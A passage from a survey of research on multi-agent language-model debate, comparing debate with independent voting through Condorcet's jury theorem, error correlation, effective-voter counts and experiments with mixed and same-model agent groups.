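Human involvement makes it harder to tell whether agents polarize one another on Moltbook, the 2026 social platform whose posters are agents. A person who runs an agent can write its instructions or tell it what to post. If the supporters of two parties each gave their agents their own views, the agents might form two camps that reproduce a human division. Researchers could not detect this from posts alone. They would need to know each agent's model and instructions, or add agents whose instructions they had written and compare those agents' posts before and after contact with others.

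### What such simulations can say about people

Piao and colleagues argue that the similarities between agents and people are systematic. But the two can show similar patterns for different reasons. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about party conflict, so an agent given a partisan role may reproduce what people write about partisans. Cau and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2025), who found that networks generated by language models overestimate political homophily, which would make simulated echo chambers look stronger than human ones.

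A simulation could also err in the opposite direction, by making contact between camps look like a much better remedy than it would be in a human population. Copies of a model share a leaning, which can pull both camps towards one answer once they are in contact, whereas people on opposite sides have no such common pull. Cau and colleagues warn that simulations may overestimate consensus for this reason.

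Larooij and Törnberg describe their findings as a starting point. They point out that simulations of this kind are even harder to check against real data than conventional ones, and that theirs does not account for whether people would enjoy using the redesigned platform. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) adds that earlier studies of polarization among agents had not measured how well the groups performed tasks. Those studies therefore cannot show whether a divided group of agents is more or less likely to be right than a united one.

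A more modest use is to compare possible changes to a platform before testing them on people, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes. Field experiments are expensive, and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. A simulation can help researchers choose what to test first, but it may also lead them to discard changes that fail among agents but would work among people.

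## Discussion compared with independent voting

Agents that still disagree can give one answer by voting. In independent voting, they vote before reading one another's replies. Debate is worth the extra computation only if the group's answer is correct more often after the debate than it would have been with this early vote. Comparing debate with a single agent can't show whether debate improves on voting, because voting alone often beats a single agent.

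### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His *jury theorem* has three premises:

1. The question has two possible answers, one of which is right.
2. Every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is above one half.
3. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

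If these hold, a majority of three or more voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) is right more often than one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. Take five voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

$$0.7^5 + 5\,(0.7^4)(0.3) + 10\,(0.7^3)(0.3^2) = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837$$

If five voters are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time.

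Copies of one model can lose this gain even if they never see each other's answers, because the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 45 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average is still 70 per cent, but a majority vote of five copies is right on 99.9 per cent of the easier questions and 40.7 per cent of the harder ones, or 70.3 per cent overall.

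Most test questions have more than two options. For these, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote still finds the right answer if agents give it more often than any other, even if they give it less than half the time. Their guarantee applies only above $K/\Delta^2$ agents, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Delta$ is the right answer's lead over the next most common one. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that means more than 100 agents, so the guarantee does not cover a group of five.

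### What discussion adds and what it uses up

Discussion lets agents share information that early votes leave out. The four village leaders could not identify North Hill by voting before they talked, because each lacked facts that the others held. An agent may also spot a mistake in a peer's argument. But once the agents have read one another's answers, their errors are no longer independent.

Better individual answers after a debate are weak evidence that the debate helped the group. If discussion raises each of the five voters' accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent but also makes them unanimous, the group is right 80 per cent of the time, whereas a vote before the discussion would have been right 83.7 per cent of the time. If all five instead adopt the first majority's answer, each voter's accuracy rises to 83.7 per cent but the group's answer never changes. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and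 colleagues, peers' reasoning improved individual answers, but the vote was exactly as accurate as it was after solitary reconsideration.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much independence survives. They ran groups of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B, and compared debate with a control in which the agents reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right, the three count as

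$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.5 voters. On questions that had divided the agents at the start, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, and twelve rounds of solitary reconsideration left 1.70 to 2.10. In the main experiment, with three rounds, debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers than the control, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama.

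An effective number of voters near one means that, once you know one agent's final answer, the others' answers add almost no information. The group can still be more accurate than a single agent. If three agents all adopt the answer of their first majority, they count as one voter, but that voter is as accurate as the original vote of three.

The debating groups were more accurate than a vote on their first answers, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points for Llama, though the Llama difference is statistically uncertain. Batra and colleagues describe the vote as using the same amount of computation as the debate, but it counts only three replies, while each debate produced twelve.

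### Five agents before and after debate

Choi and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets covering arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. The researchers then either took a vote at once or let the agents debate. These are the average accuracies:

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
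| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, every agent reads all the others, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate with fewer connections, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| The same, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Debate through one central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Independent voting scored higher than every form of debate, but for Qwen the whole gap came from mathematics. On the two mathematical sets, Qwen's vote scored 99.0 and 94.0 per cent and its two-round debate 76.0 and 88.7. On the other five sets, the debate averaged 70.3 per cent and the vote 69.1. For Llama, the vote led on those five sets as well as on mathematics, by 66.1 per cent to 64.7. Each set had between 100 and 300 questions, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the sets, the vote and one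 round of debate always scored within a point of each other.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts answers from the agents' replies. On GSM8K with Qwen, debate scored 75.3 per cent and voting 67.0 with the extraction method from the original debate paper by Du and colleagues. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 and voting 94.0. Choi and colleagues suspect that some of the gains in earlier papers came from correct answers that the program had misread.

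### Why copies might gain nothing by talking

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that discussion among similar agents does not raise the expected chance of a right answer. It rests on four premises:

1. An agent's belief consists of one positive number for each possible answer, and the agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that number's share of the total.
2. All agents start with the same numbers.
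3. Every agent reads every answer, including its own.
4. After reading, it adds 1 to an answer's number for each agent that gave that answer.

Let $A$ be the total of an agent's numbers, $p$ the share of the right answer and $N$ the number of agents. Since the agents share the same belief, an average of $Np$ of them give the right answer, so the expected new share is

$$\frac{Ap + Np}{A+N} = p$$

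A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, and each answer given adds 1 to the matching weight. If four agents answer correctly, the right answer's share of the total weight rises from 0.70 to 11/15, or 0.73. If only two do, it falls to 9/15, or 0.60. The expected share is still 0.70.

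In this model, the vote is most accurate before any discussion, because afterwards a run of wrong answers shifts all the agents together. In this example the vote is right 83.7 per cent of the time before the discussion and 82.6 per cent after one round. If the agents hold their beliefs weakly, with 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 7 and 3, the accuracy after one round falls to 78.0 per cent.

As evidence, Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents stays almost flat from round to round, but their series starts in round 1, after the agents have read one another's first answers. In round 1, Qwen agents were right on 54.0 per cent of the arithmetic problems, compared with 81.4 per cent for a single agent. On formal logic, their accuracy fell from 49.4 per cent in round 1 to 40.5 per cent in round 5. On these tasks, debate did worse than the theory predicts, which is no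 change on average.

Premise 4 is the most questionable. An agent that only counts answers gives a proof and a guess the same weight, so the model assumes away the improvement that debate is meant to produce. The large gains on the logic puzzles suggest that agents able to check one another's claims may drift towards the truth. The model also predicts that an agent reconsidering alone gains no accuracy on average, but reconsidering alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy on contested questions by about five points.

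Premise 2 fails for unequal agents. Suppose three agents have shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for the right answer, and each agent's numbers add up to 10. After one round the expected shares are 0.85, 0.62 and 0.62. The average is still 0.70, but the best agent has become worse and the others slightly better. If the best agent is also more confident, with 27 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, the average rises to 0.71. If one of the weaker agents is the more confident one, the average falls. Choi and colleagues show that the average is guaranteed to stay constant when all the agents are equally confident and all read one another. Discussion in a mixed group can therefore help if the more accurate agents are more confident, and do harm if the less accurate ones are.

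Premise 3 fails when agents read only some of their peers. In a line of three agents, for example, the middle agent sees two peers and the others see one each, so their beliefs diverge. Choi and colleagues expect the effect to be small over a few rounds.

The researchers also tried to improve debate by making agents follow the majority. In one version an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous majority, and in another it adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. These changes raised the average accuracy of two-round debates among Qwen agents from 73.3 to about 76.3 per cent, close to the 76.9 per cent from voting without debate. When the researchers let an agent keep any right answer it had given, which requires an answer key, five-round debates reached 82.9 per cent. Ordinary five-round debates reached 70.8 per cent, which suggests that agents can lose about 12 points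 of accuracy by giving up right answers.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Two 2024 papers raised the early question of whether discussion is worth the extra computation. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat a vote over independent answers, and that Wang and colleagues found that a single agent with a strong prompt matched the best discussion procedures on most reasoning tasks.

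The largest comparison of 2026, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), tested 23 open models. For each model, it compared the result of a three-round debate among three agents, which produces nine replies, with a vote over nine independent replies.

| Task (100 problems each) | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
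| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate clearly outperformed a single agent, but not the vote. The only statistically significant difference between debate and voting was on CommonSenseQA, where voting did better. The comparison also gives debate an advantage, because it matches the number of replies but not the number of tokens. Debating agents have to reread their peers' messages, so the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens, enough for a vote of about thirty replies.

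Debate corrected mistakes, but a vote among nine independent answers corrected as many. During debate, changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by almost two to one. When the first majority was wrong, groups of copies of the same model overturned it 42.9 per cent of the time.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. In long debates, the transcript filled the models' context window (the amount of text they can process at once), and some agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. When the researchers reran those debates with more room, voting's lead over debate in one set of comparisons fell from 1.84 points to 0.06.

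*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares debate with a vote over independent answers at equal token budgets. At six budgets from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens, the difference between the two ranged from −0.40 to +0.67 points, always within the margin of error. Groups did better than a single agent given the same number of tokens to reason longer, whether or not the group's agents exchanged messages.

Agents that revise their answers alone can be more accurate than agents that debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), solitary revision scored 66.7, 65.3 and 47.7 per cent on hard MMLU questions with three small models, while debate scored 60.7, 62.0 and 45.0 per cent and used 2.2 to 2.8 times as many tokens. For two of the models, a single agent told to work carefully and check its answer did at least as well as solitary revision, with about a tenth of the tokens. On hard arithmetic, however, the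 same instruction made one model less accurate than when it simply answered.

These results come mostly from small open models and from questions that every agent sees in full. They don't apply to tasks where agents hold different facts, which is where the case for discussion is strongest.

### Voting and consensus rules after a discussion

In the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 46.4 per cent of systems decide by majority vote and 20.6 per cent by talking until everyone agrees. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied only the decision rule in *Voting or Consensus?*. Three Llama 3 8B agents with expert personas either talked for three rounds and then voted, or stopped as soon as enough of them agreed. The table averages results across three voting rules and across three consensus rules. Scores are accuracies, except on SQuAD 2.0, where they measure overlap with the right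 answer.

| Test | One agent, step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average, and voting works better for reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points on average. The voting advantage depends heavily on MuSR, where the small model often failed to follow the instructions except under voting. Llama 3 70B followed them under every rule, and the large gain disappeared. Consensus scored higher on all three knowledge tests, but only its 4.9-point lead on MMLU-Pro was larger than the variation between runs.

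Consensus groups also stopped talking sooner, after 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 3.4 for voting groups. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall with more rounds of discussion before voting and to rise with more agents. A fourth voting rule, which let agents approve as many answers as they liked, ended without a decision 59 per cent of the time because the agents tended to approve everything.

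### Exchange with less copying

If early answers are valuable because they are independent, a better procedure might keep some of the discussion while reducing the pressure to copy. There is some evidence for four such changes.

Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two replies, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier answer and the agent's text as a peer's. This multiplied the odds that the agent would choose the answer now labelled as its own by 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma, while moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed the odds by at most about 3 per cent. Agents thus favour whatever the prompt presents as their own. Hiding these labels might increase copying, since agents would have one less reason to keep their answers, and in Hu and Qu's test small models adopted wrong answers more often when speakers were not named.

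Calling a peer a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public barely affected Qwen or Llama, but describing it as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds of adopting its answer by between 1.8 and 6.7. Anonymity would therefore also hide useful information if the record were accurate. These effects were measured on single replies, so they don't show how accurate a whole anonymous debate would be or how many correct minorities would keep their answers.

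**Fewer connections.** Choi and colleagues found that letting agents read only some of their peers changed average accuracy by about a point or less, and the results stayed below the early vote. Kaesberg and colleagues restricted contact more severely. Their agents drafted answers separately, then saw only one another's latest solutions and did not converse. This raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 7.4 points over ordinary discussion, while separate first drafts followed by normal discussion raised it by 3.3. The final answers also resembled one another less. Sharing reasons but withholding the final answers lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and made the answers more alike. These results come from one model and one set of yes-or-no questions.

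Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared private votes cast with and without prior exchange between agents. Each agent in a failed system voted on which component had caused the failure after reading the session log, writing a self-assessment, sharing those assessments, or questioning the other agents. Sharing made the agents converge on the same component, often the wrong one. Questioning broke up that agreement but did not recover the lost accuracy. Self-assessment without sharing beat a single evaluating model in all nine combinations of model and test, and the full procedure did so in eight.

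Consensus rules require agents to agree before they stop, but removing that requirement doesn't preserve much dissent. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, agents were free to differ, yet 94 to 99 per cent of initially divided groups were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36 per cent when agents reconsidered alone. In the three-round debates, 73 to 83 per cent of the groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity settled on the initial majority's answer. When the lone agent had been right, most of these groups probably abandoned the correct answer.

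Unanimous groups gain little from debate, since no agent has a different answer to offer. Debating only when first answers differ would skip almost four fifths of the questions in the GPT-4o experiment. A method called DOWN similarly uses debate only on questions where the model's confidence is low. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested whether three first answers can also predict where debate will help. The answers could be used to identify questions on which debate does no harm, but not those on which it helps.

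*HCP-MAD* (2026) uses debate in stages, then takes a weighted vote among independent agents and agents that have reviewed the debate. It scored 54.04 per cent on GPQA, compared with 52.53 per cent when the last stage was a simple majority vote of independent agents. Those percentages fit a 198-question test, which makes the difference three questions.

Debating only the contested questions saves money, but it doesn't protect correct minorities. A minority exists only where the answers differ, so every question with a correct minority still goes to debate, where a lone correct agent is likely to give way. Recording the first votes costs nothing extra and lets whoever uses the answer see whether the agents agreed from the start or only after debate.

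## Loss of diversity and the effect of mixing different models

Agents can correct a mistake only if at least one of them hasn't made it. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes before they interact, and debate then removes many of the remaining differences. A group has *diversity* to the extent that its agents differ in ways that can change the group's answer. Researchers have tried to increase diversity by varying the randomness of the agents' replies, giving the agents different personas and running them on different models.

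### Measuring what a debate removes

In 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues counted *consensus clusters*, the number of different answers in the group after each round. The count tended to fall when agents debated and to rise when they reviewed their own earlier replies instead.

A count of answers doesn't register how many agents hold each one. Suppose again that three agents have answered B and two F, and that one F agent switches. The group still has two clusters, although it is closer to agreement. The *entropy* of the answers does register the switch:

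$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of agents that gave answer $a$. The quantity $2^H$ expresses the entropy as an effective number of answers.

| Answers of five agents | Clusters | Entropy $H$ | Effective number of answers $2^H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three B, two F | 2 | 0.97 | 1.96 |
| Four B, one F | 2 | 0.72 | 1.65 |
| Five B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Researchers can also compare the agents' texts using *embeddings*, which represent each text as a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distances between lists measure how much the messages differ. But these distances don't reliably show whether agents agree on an answer. Five explanations of the same answer may be far apart because their styles differ, while two calculations that differ only in one minus sign are close together and end in different answers.

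Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the effective number of different answers, $2^H$, in groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM-Hard, a set of numerical word problems, 30 agents that had debated for two rounds gave effectively 1.8 different answers, compared with about 6 for agents that had reconsidered alone. On difficult four-option questions from MMLU, debate could reduce diversity very little, because the copies' first answers already agreed at 0.97 on a scale where 1 is unanimity.

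They explain the loss with a simple model. An agent outside the majority adopts the majority's answer with probability $\alpha$ for each majority peer that it reads. When nearly all peers are in the majority and the agent reads $k$ of them per round, the chance that it still holds out after $\tau$ rounds is

$$(1-\alpha)^{k\tau}$$

How much agents come to agree depends on the number of peers each one reads multiplied by the number of rounds. In groups of ten on GSM-Hard, agents that read two peers for six rounds and agents that read four peers for three rounds ended with nearly the same agreement, between 0.66 and 0.69. The results matched less closely when exchanges were very short. Limiting how many peers each agent can read therefore preserves little dissent if the discussion then runs for more rounds.

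### Different words, same judgment

On GSM-Hard, solitary reconsideration left more than three times as many effective answers as debate, but the extra answers did not make the groups more accurate. The two procedures' accuracy differed by less than five points, and many of the extra answers were different wrong numbers.

Personas add variety of an even less useful kind. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 eccentric personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how much they differed by embedding each description in the model that would play it. The score of a team is the determinant of the table of similarities between its personas. For three personas that all have similarity $s$ to one another, it is

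$$D = (1-s)^2(1+2s)$$

This gives 1 for unrelated personas, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.5 and 0.03 when $s$ is 0.9. For each of the 23 small open models, the researchers formed eleven teams of three, ranging from the most redundant to the most varied, and had them debate.

Even the teams with the most varied personas scored lower on average than plain copies without personas, which suggests that groups were not held back by a lack of persona variety. Teams of three near-identical personas did worst, scoring 4.3 points below plain copies on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonSenseQA. More varied teams recovered part of this loss, including 2.9 points on MMLU. The agents' first answers differed no more in varied teams than in teams with near-identical personas. Ferreira and colleagues suspect that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. The loss was smaller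 for stronger models, so it may not carry over to much larger ones.

Running the copies at different temperatures had no measurable effect. Votes over answers generated at several temperatures scored 0.1 to 0.4 points lower than votes over answers generated at a single temperature, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How many independent voters a group is worth

The formula that Batra and colleagues used to count three agents as a smaller number of independent voters extends to groups of any size. Let $r$ be the correlation between two agents' errors. If the errors are independent, the share of agents that are wrong on a question has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for one agent. If every pair has correlation $r$, the variance is larger by the factor $1+(n-1)r$. The group then counts as the number of independent voters that would have the same variance:

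$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Leslie Kish gave a correction in 1965 for surveys that sample clusters of similar respondents. Under this correction, five voters with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent voters.

| Agents | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
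| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

The effective number of votes can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the average correlation between the models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models that evaluated other models' work, which limits the effective number to about 2.6. Five of the models gave 1.96 effective votes, and adding the other four raised that by 0.22.

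The effective number of voters does not measure how much voting improves accuracy. The five copies in the earlier example, which found half the questions easy and half hard, have an error correlation of 0.30, so they count as 2.3 voters. Yet their vote is hardly more accurate than a single copy.

An average correlation can also hide which agents are correlated. Three identical agents and two independent ones have an average correlation of 0.3 and again count as 2.3 voters, although the three identical agents decide every vote. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) therefore treats errors that all judges share separately from errors concentrated in a subgroup.

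Some researchers measure agreement instead of error correlation, which can make a group of accurate agents look redundant. Two independent agents that are each right 95 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions agree 90.5 per cent of the time. With 0.905 as $r$, five such agents count as 1.1 independent voters instead of 5. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models give the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations, with a correlation of 0.52. But the estimate is based on how the models' yes votes cluster, so five perfect models would count as one because their votes would always match. The models' errors may be less correlated than 0.52 suggests.

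*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out the error that remains when the number of models grows without limit. In its mathematical model, a question has a difficulty common to all the models, and each model adds chance variation of its own. A very large majority is wrong whenever the common difficulty makes each model more likely to be wrong than right. If each model has accuracy $\alpha$ and the common part has weight $\rho$, the error tends to

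$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 70 per cent of the time, the remaining error is 12 per cent at $\rho = 0.2$ and 23 per cent at $\rho = 0.5$. It disappears only at $\rho = 0$, the case that Condorcet's theorem covers. (The weight $\rho$ applies to the hidden difficulty scores, so it is not the same number as $r$.)

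### Whether different models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

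Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers, by 2 to 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more, even after controlling for company and architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, shared 99.9 per cent of their wrong answers, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

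Models can share a wrong answer without sharing any training data, because some wrong options seem plausible to anyone who only partly understands the question. Whatever the cause, wrong votes often beat the right answer when they fall on one option, but rarely when they are spread over several.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that, on average, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

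In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy can matter more than variety. Employers hired better applicants when each used a recent model from a different company than when they used randomly chosen models, even though the recent models' ratings were more similar.

### Mixed groups and their best member

The best-known case for mixing models comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*. The paper tests four existing debate procedures, choosing at random whether GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B writes each reply. It reports average accuracy over nine test sets of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

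| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed | Reported gain over the two models' average | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 6.4% | 2.4 points |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% | 8.2% | 2.3 points |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% | 4.0% | 0.3 points |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | 2.7% | −1.7 points |

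The reported gains are relative to the average of the two models, which a mixture can beat merely by relying on the better one. Compared with the better model, which anyone with a choice would use, the gain is about two points at best. In the standard debate, the models do complement each other to some extent. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, the mixed group scored 70.1 per cent, while single-model groups scored 64.3 and 62.2. On MATH, however, the mixed group scored 71.1, while GPT-4o-mini debating with itself scored 75.4.

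The study did not test a vote over independent answers from the same two models, so it can't show whether the discussion contributed to the gain. A single GPT-4o-mini that reasoned step by step averaged 77.0 per cent over the nine sets, slightly more than any mixed debate. The comparison is a little unfair because the standard debate prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and adding this request improved the mixed groups too.

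Ferreira and colleagues supplied the missing control by comparing debates in 80 teams of three different models with votes over nine independent answers from each team's models. Debate averaged 88.4 per cent accuracy and voting 89.4. Accuracy rose with the strength of the members, from 75.6 per cent for teams of weak models to 93.7 for teams of strong ones. After controlling for strength, teams drawn from more model families were no more accurate.

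Pooling did help weak models. In 19 cases on knowledge questions, a mixed debate beat its best member's single answer by ten points or more. In those cases, a vote over the same models gained more than the debate, 16.4 points on average against 13.5. These were the debates' best cases, and part of the gain must come from counting nine answers instead of one.

### When a weak model pulls a strong one down

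*The Cost of Consensus* tested pairs of small models and found that in six of eight comparisons the mixed group did worse than a group made up only of the better model. On GSM-Hard, a debate among Qwen2.5-7B agents scored 58.8 per cent, and adding Llama-3.1-8B agents lowered the score to 33.7 per cent. Llama agents scored 39.3 per cent by themselves, so the mixed group did worse than either model's agents did by themselves.

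The opposite happened when Llama debated with Ministral-3-8B. The mixed group scored 62.0 per cent, while the all-Llama and all-Ministral groups scored 39.3 and 20.7 per cent. Taking the correct answer whenever either of those two groups had it would have scored at most 60.0 per cent, so the mixed group must have solved some problems that neither of them solved, unless the difference comes from how a program read the answers. The study offers no explanation that would predict which pairs gain and which lose.

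A plain majority vote also suffers when the models differ in ability. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, two weaker agents outvoted GPT-4o-mini. On Colombian law, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This overstates the result, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

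### Whether mixed groups keep their dissent

Mixing models can raise a group's accuracy or its rate of disagreement without raising the other. *DiscoUQ* (2026) compared single-model groups with mixed groups of three Qwen3.5-27B agents and two Llama-3.1-8B agents. The mixed groups disagreed less often, on 45.6 per cent of StrategyQA questions against 53.0 for the single-model groups, and on 49.2 per cent of TruthfulQA questions (which test common misconceptions) against 54.3. The paper suggests that the weaker Llama model tended to go along with the majority.

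When the mixed groups did disagree, their disagreement was a better sign that the group's answer was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a score based on disagreement separated right from wrong group answers at 0.88 instead of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found that groups mixing Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B in equal parts agreed less after debate than groups of only Qwen. On hard MMLU questions, agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.54, which raises their ceiling on the effective number of agents from 1.2 to 1.9. However, Qwen agents agreed more than the others. On GPQA, the mixture's agreement was 0.56, about the same as in groups of only Llama (0.55) or only Ministral (0.57).

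Ferreira and colleagues report that mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of their wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams made up of copies of one model. This suggests that a team is more likely to adopt a right answer when it comes from a different model. It may also mean that wrong majorities in mixed teams more often consist of two weak models outvoting a strong one. Okawa found that mixed groups respond less to an artificial push, but that result concerns preferences between neutral options, so it doesn't settle the matter.

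### Tasks that reward spreading out

Disagreement is more clearly useful when agents have to do different things. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) had agents control drones responding to disasters on a ten-by-ten grid, where the severity of each disaster could change without warning. The agents were copies of one model, such as GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet, and most groups had members with different roles (medical, logistics and so on). After a discussion, the group either voted on one zone for all the drones or let each agent choose for itself.

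| Procedure | Share of disasters covered in time |
|---|---|
| Discussion, then each agent chooses | 95.2% |
| Same, but with identical role prompts | 89.2% |
| No discussion, each agent chooses | 84.3% |
| Random choice | 75.4% |
| Discussion, then one vote binds all | 67.9% |

Coverage was highest when the agents' choices differed moderately from the group's average, and lower when the agents all chose alike or their choices varied widely. Wu and Ito call this an inverted U and take it as evidence that partial disagreement makes groups more robust.

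The forced vote did worse than random choice, which shows how strongly the task favours spreading out. A vote that sends every drone to one zone leaves the other zones uncovered, however well the agents judged the situation. Discussion still improved results by about 11 points when the agents had different roles and could choose freely, presumably because an agent that reads where the others are going can go elsewhere. These results do not carry over to a question with one right answer, where an agent gains nothing by avoiding an answer that others have chosen.

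### How much mixing buys

On questions with one right answer, the benefit depends on how often a weaker model is right where the stronger one is wrong, and on whether the group can tell. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that variety helps only if the step that picks the final answer is good enough, and that below a certain quality of selection it does harm. Suppose a strong model is right on 80 per cent of questions and a weak one on 60, and at least one of them is right on 90. Picking between them at random gives 70 per cent and perfect picking gives 90. To match the strong model alone, the selection step must gain a share

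$$s^* = \frac{80-70}{90-70} = 0.5$$

of the distance between random and perfect picking. If the models' errors overlap more, so that at least one is right on only 84 per cent of questions, the share rises to 10/14, or 0.71. Correlated errors thus reduce the possible gain and also make it harder to reach.

Majority voting is a weak way to choose an answer when one model is much better than the rest, and debate among unequal models may be no better. Both work best when the models are about equally able and come from different developers. Under those conditions, the published gains over the better model are roughly two points, though individual tests range from clear gains to clear losses. Voting usually improves results as much as discussion does. *When Agents Disagree* also reports exploratory evidence that adding a cheaper, weaker model can improve results, but no one has yet replicated this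 finding.

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2024. Because more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, mixing the strongest systems of late 2026 could well help less. Testing that would require comparing each mixed group with its best member, given the same computing budget, and with a vote among the same models without discussion.

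## Panels of models as judges and overseers

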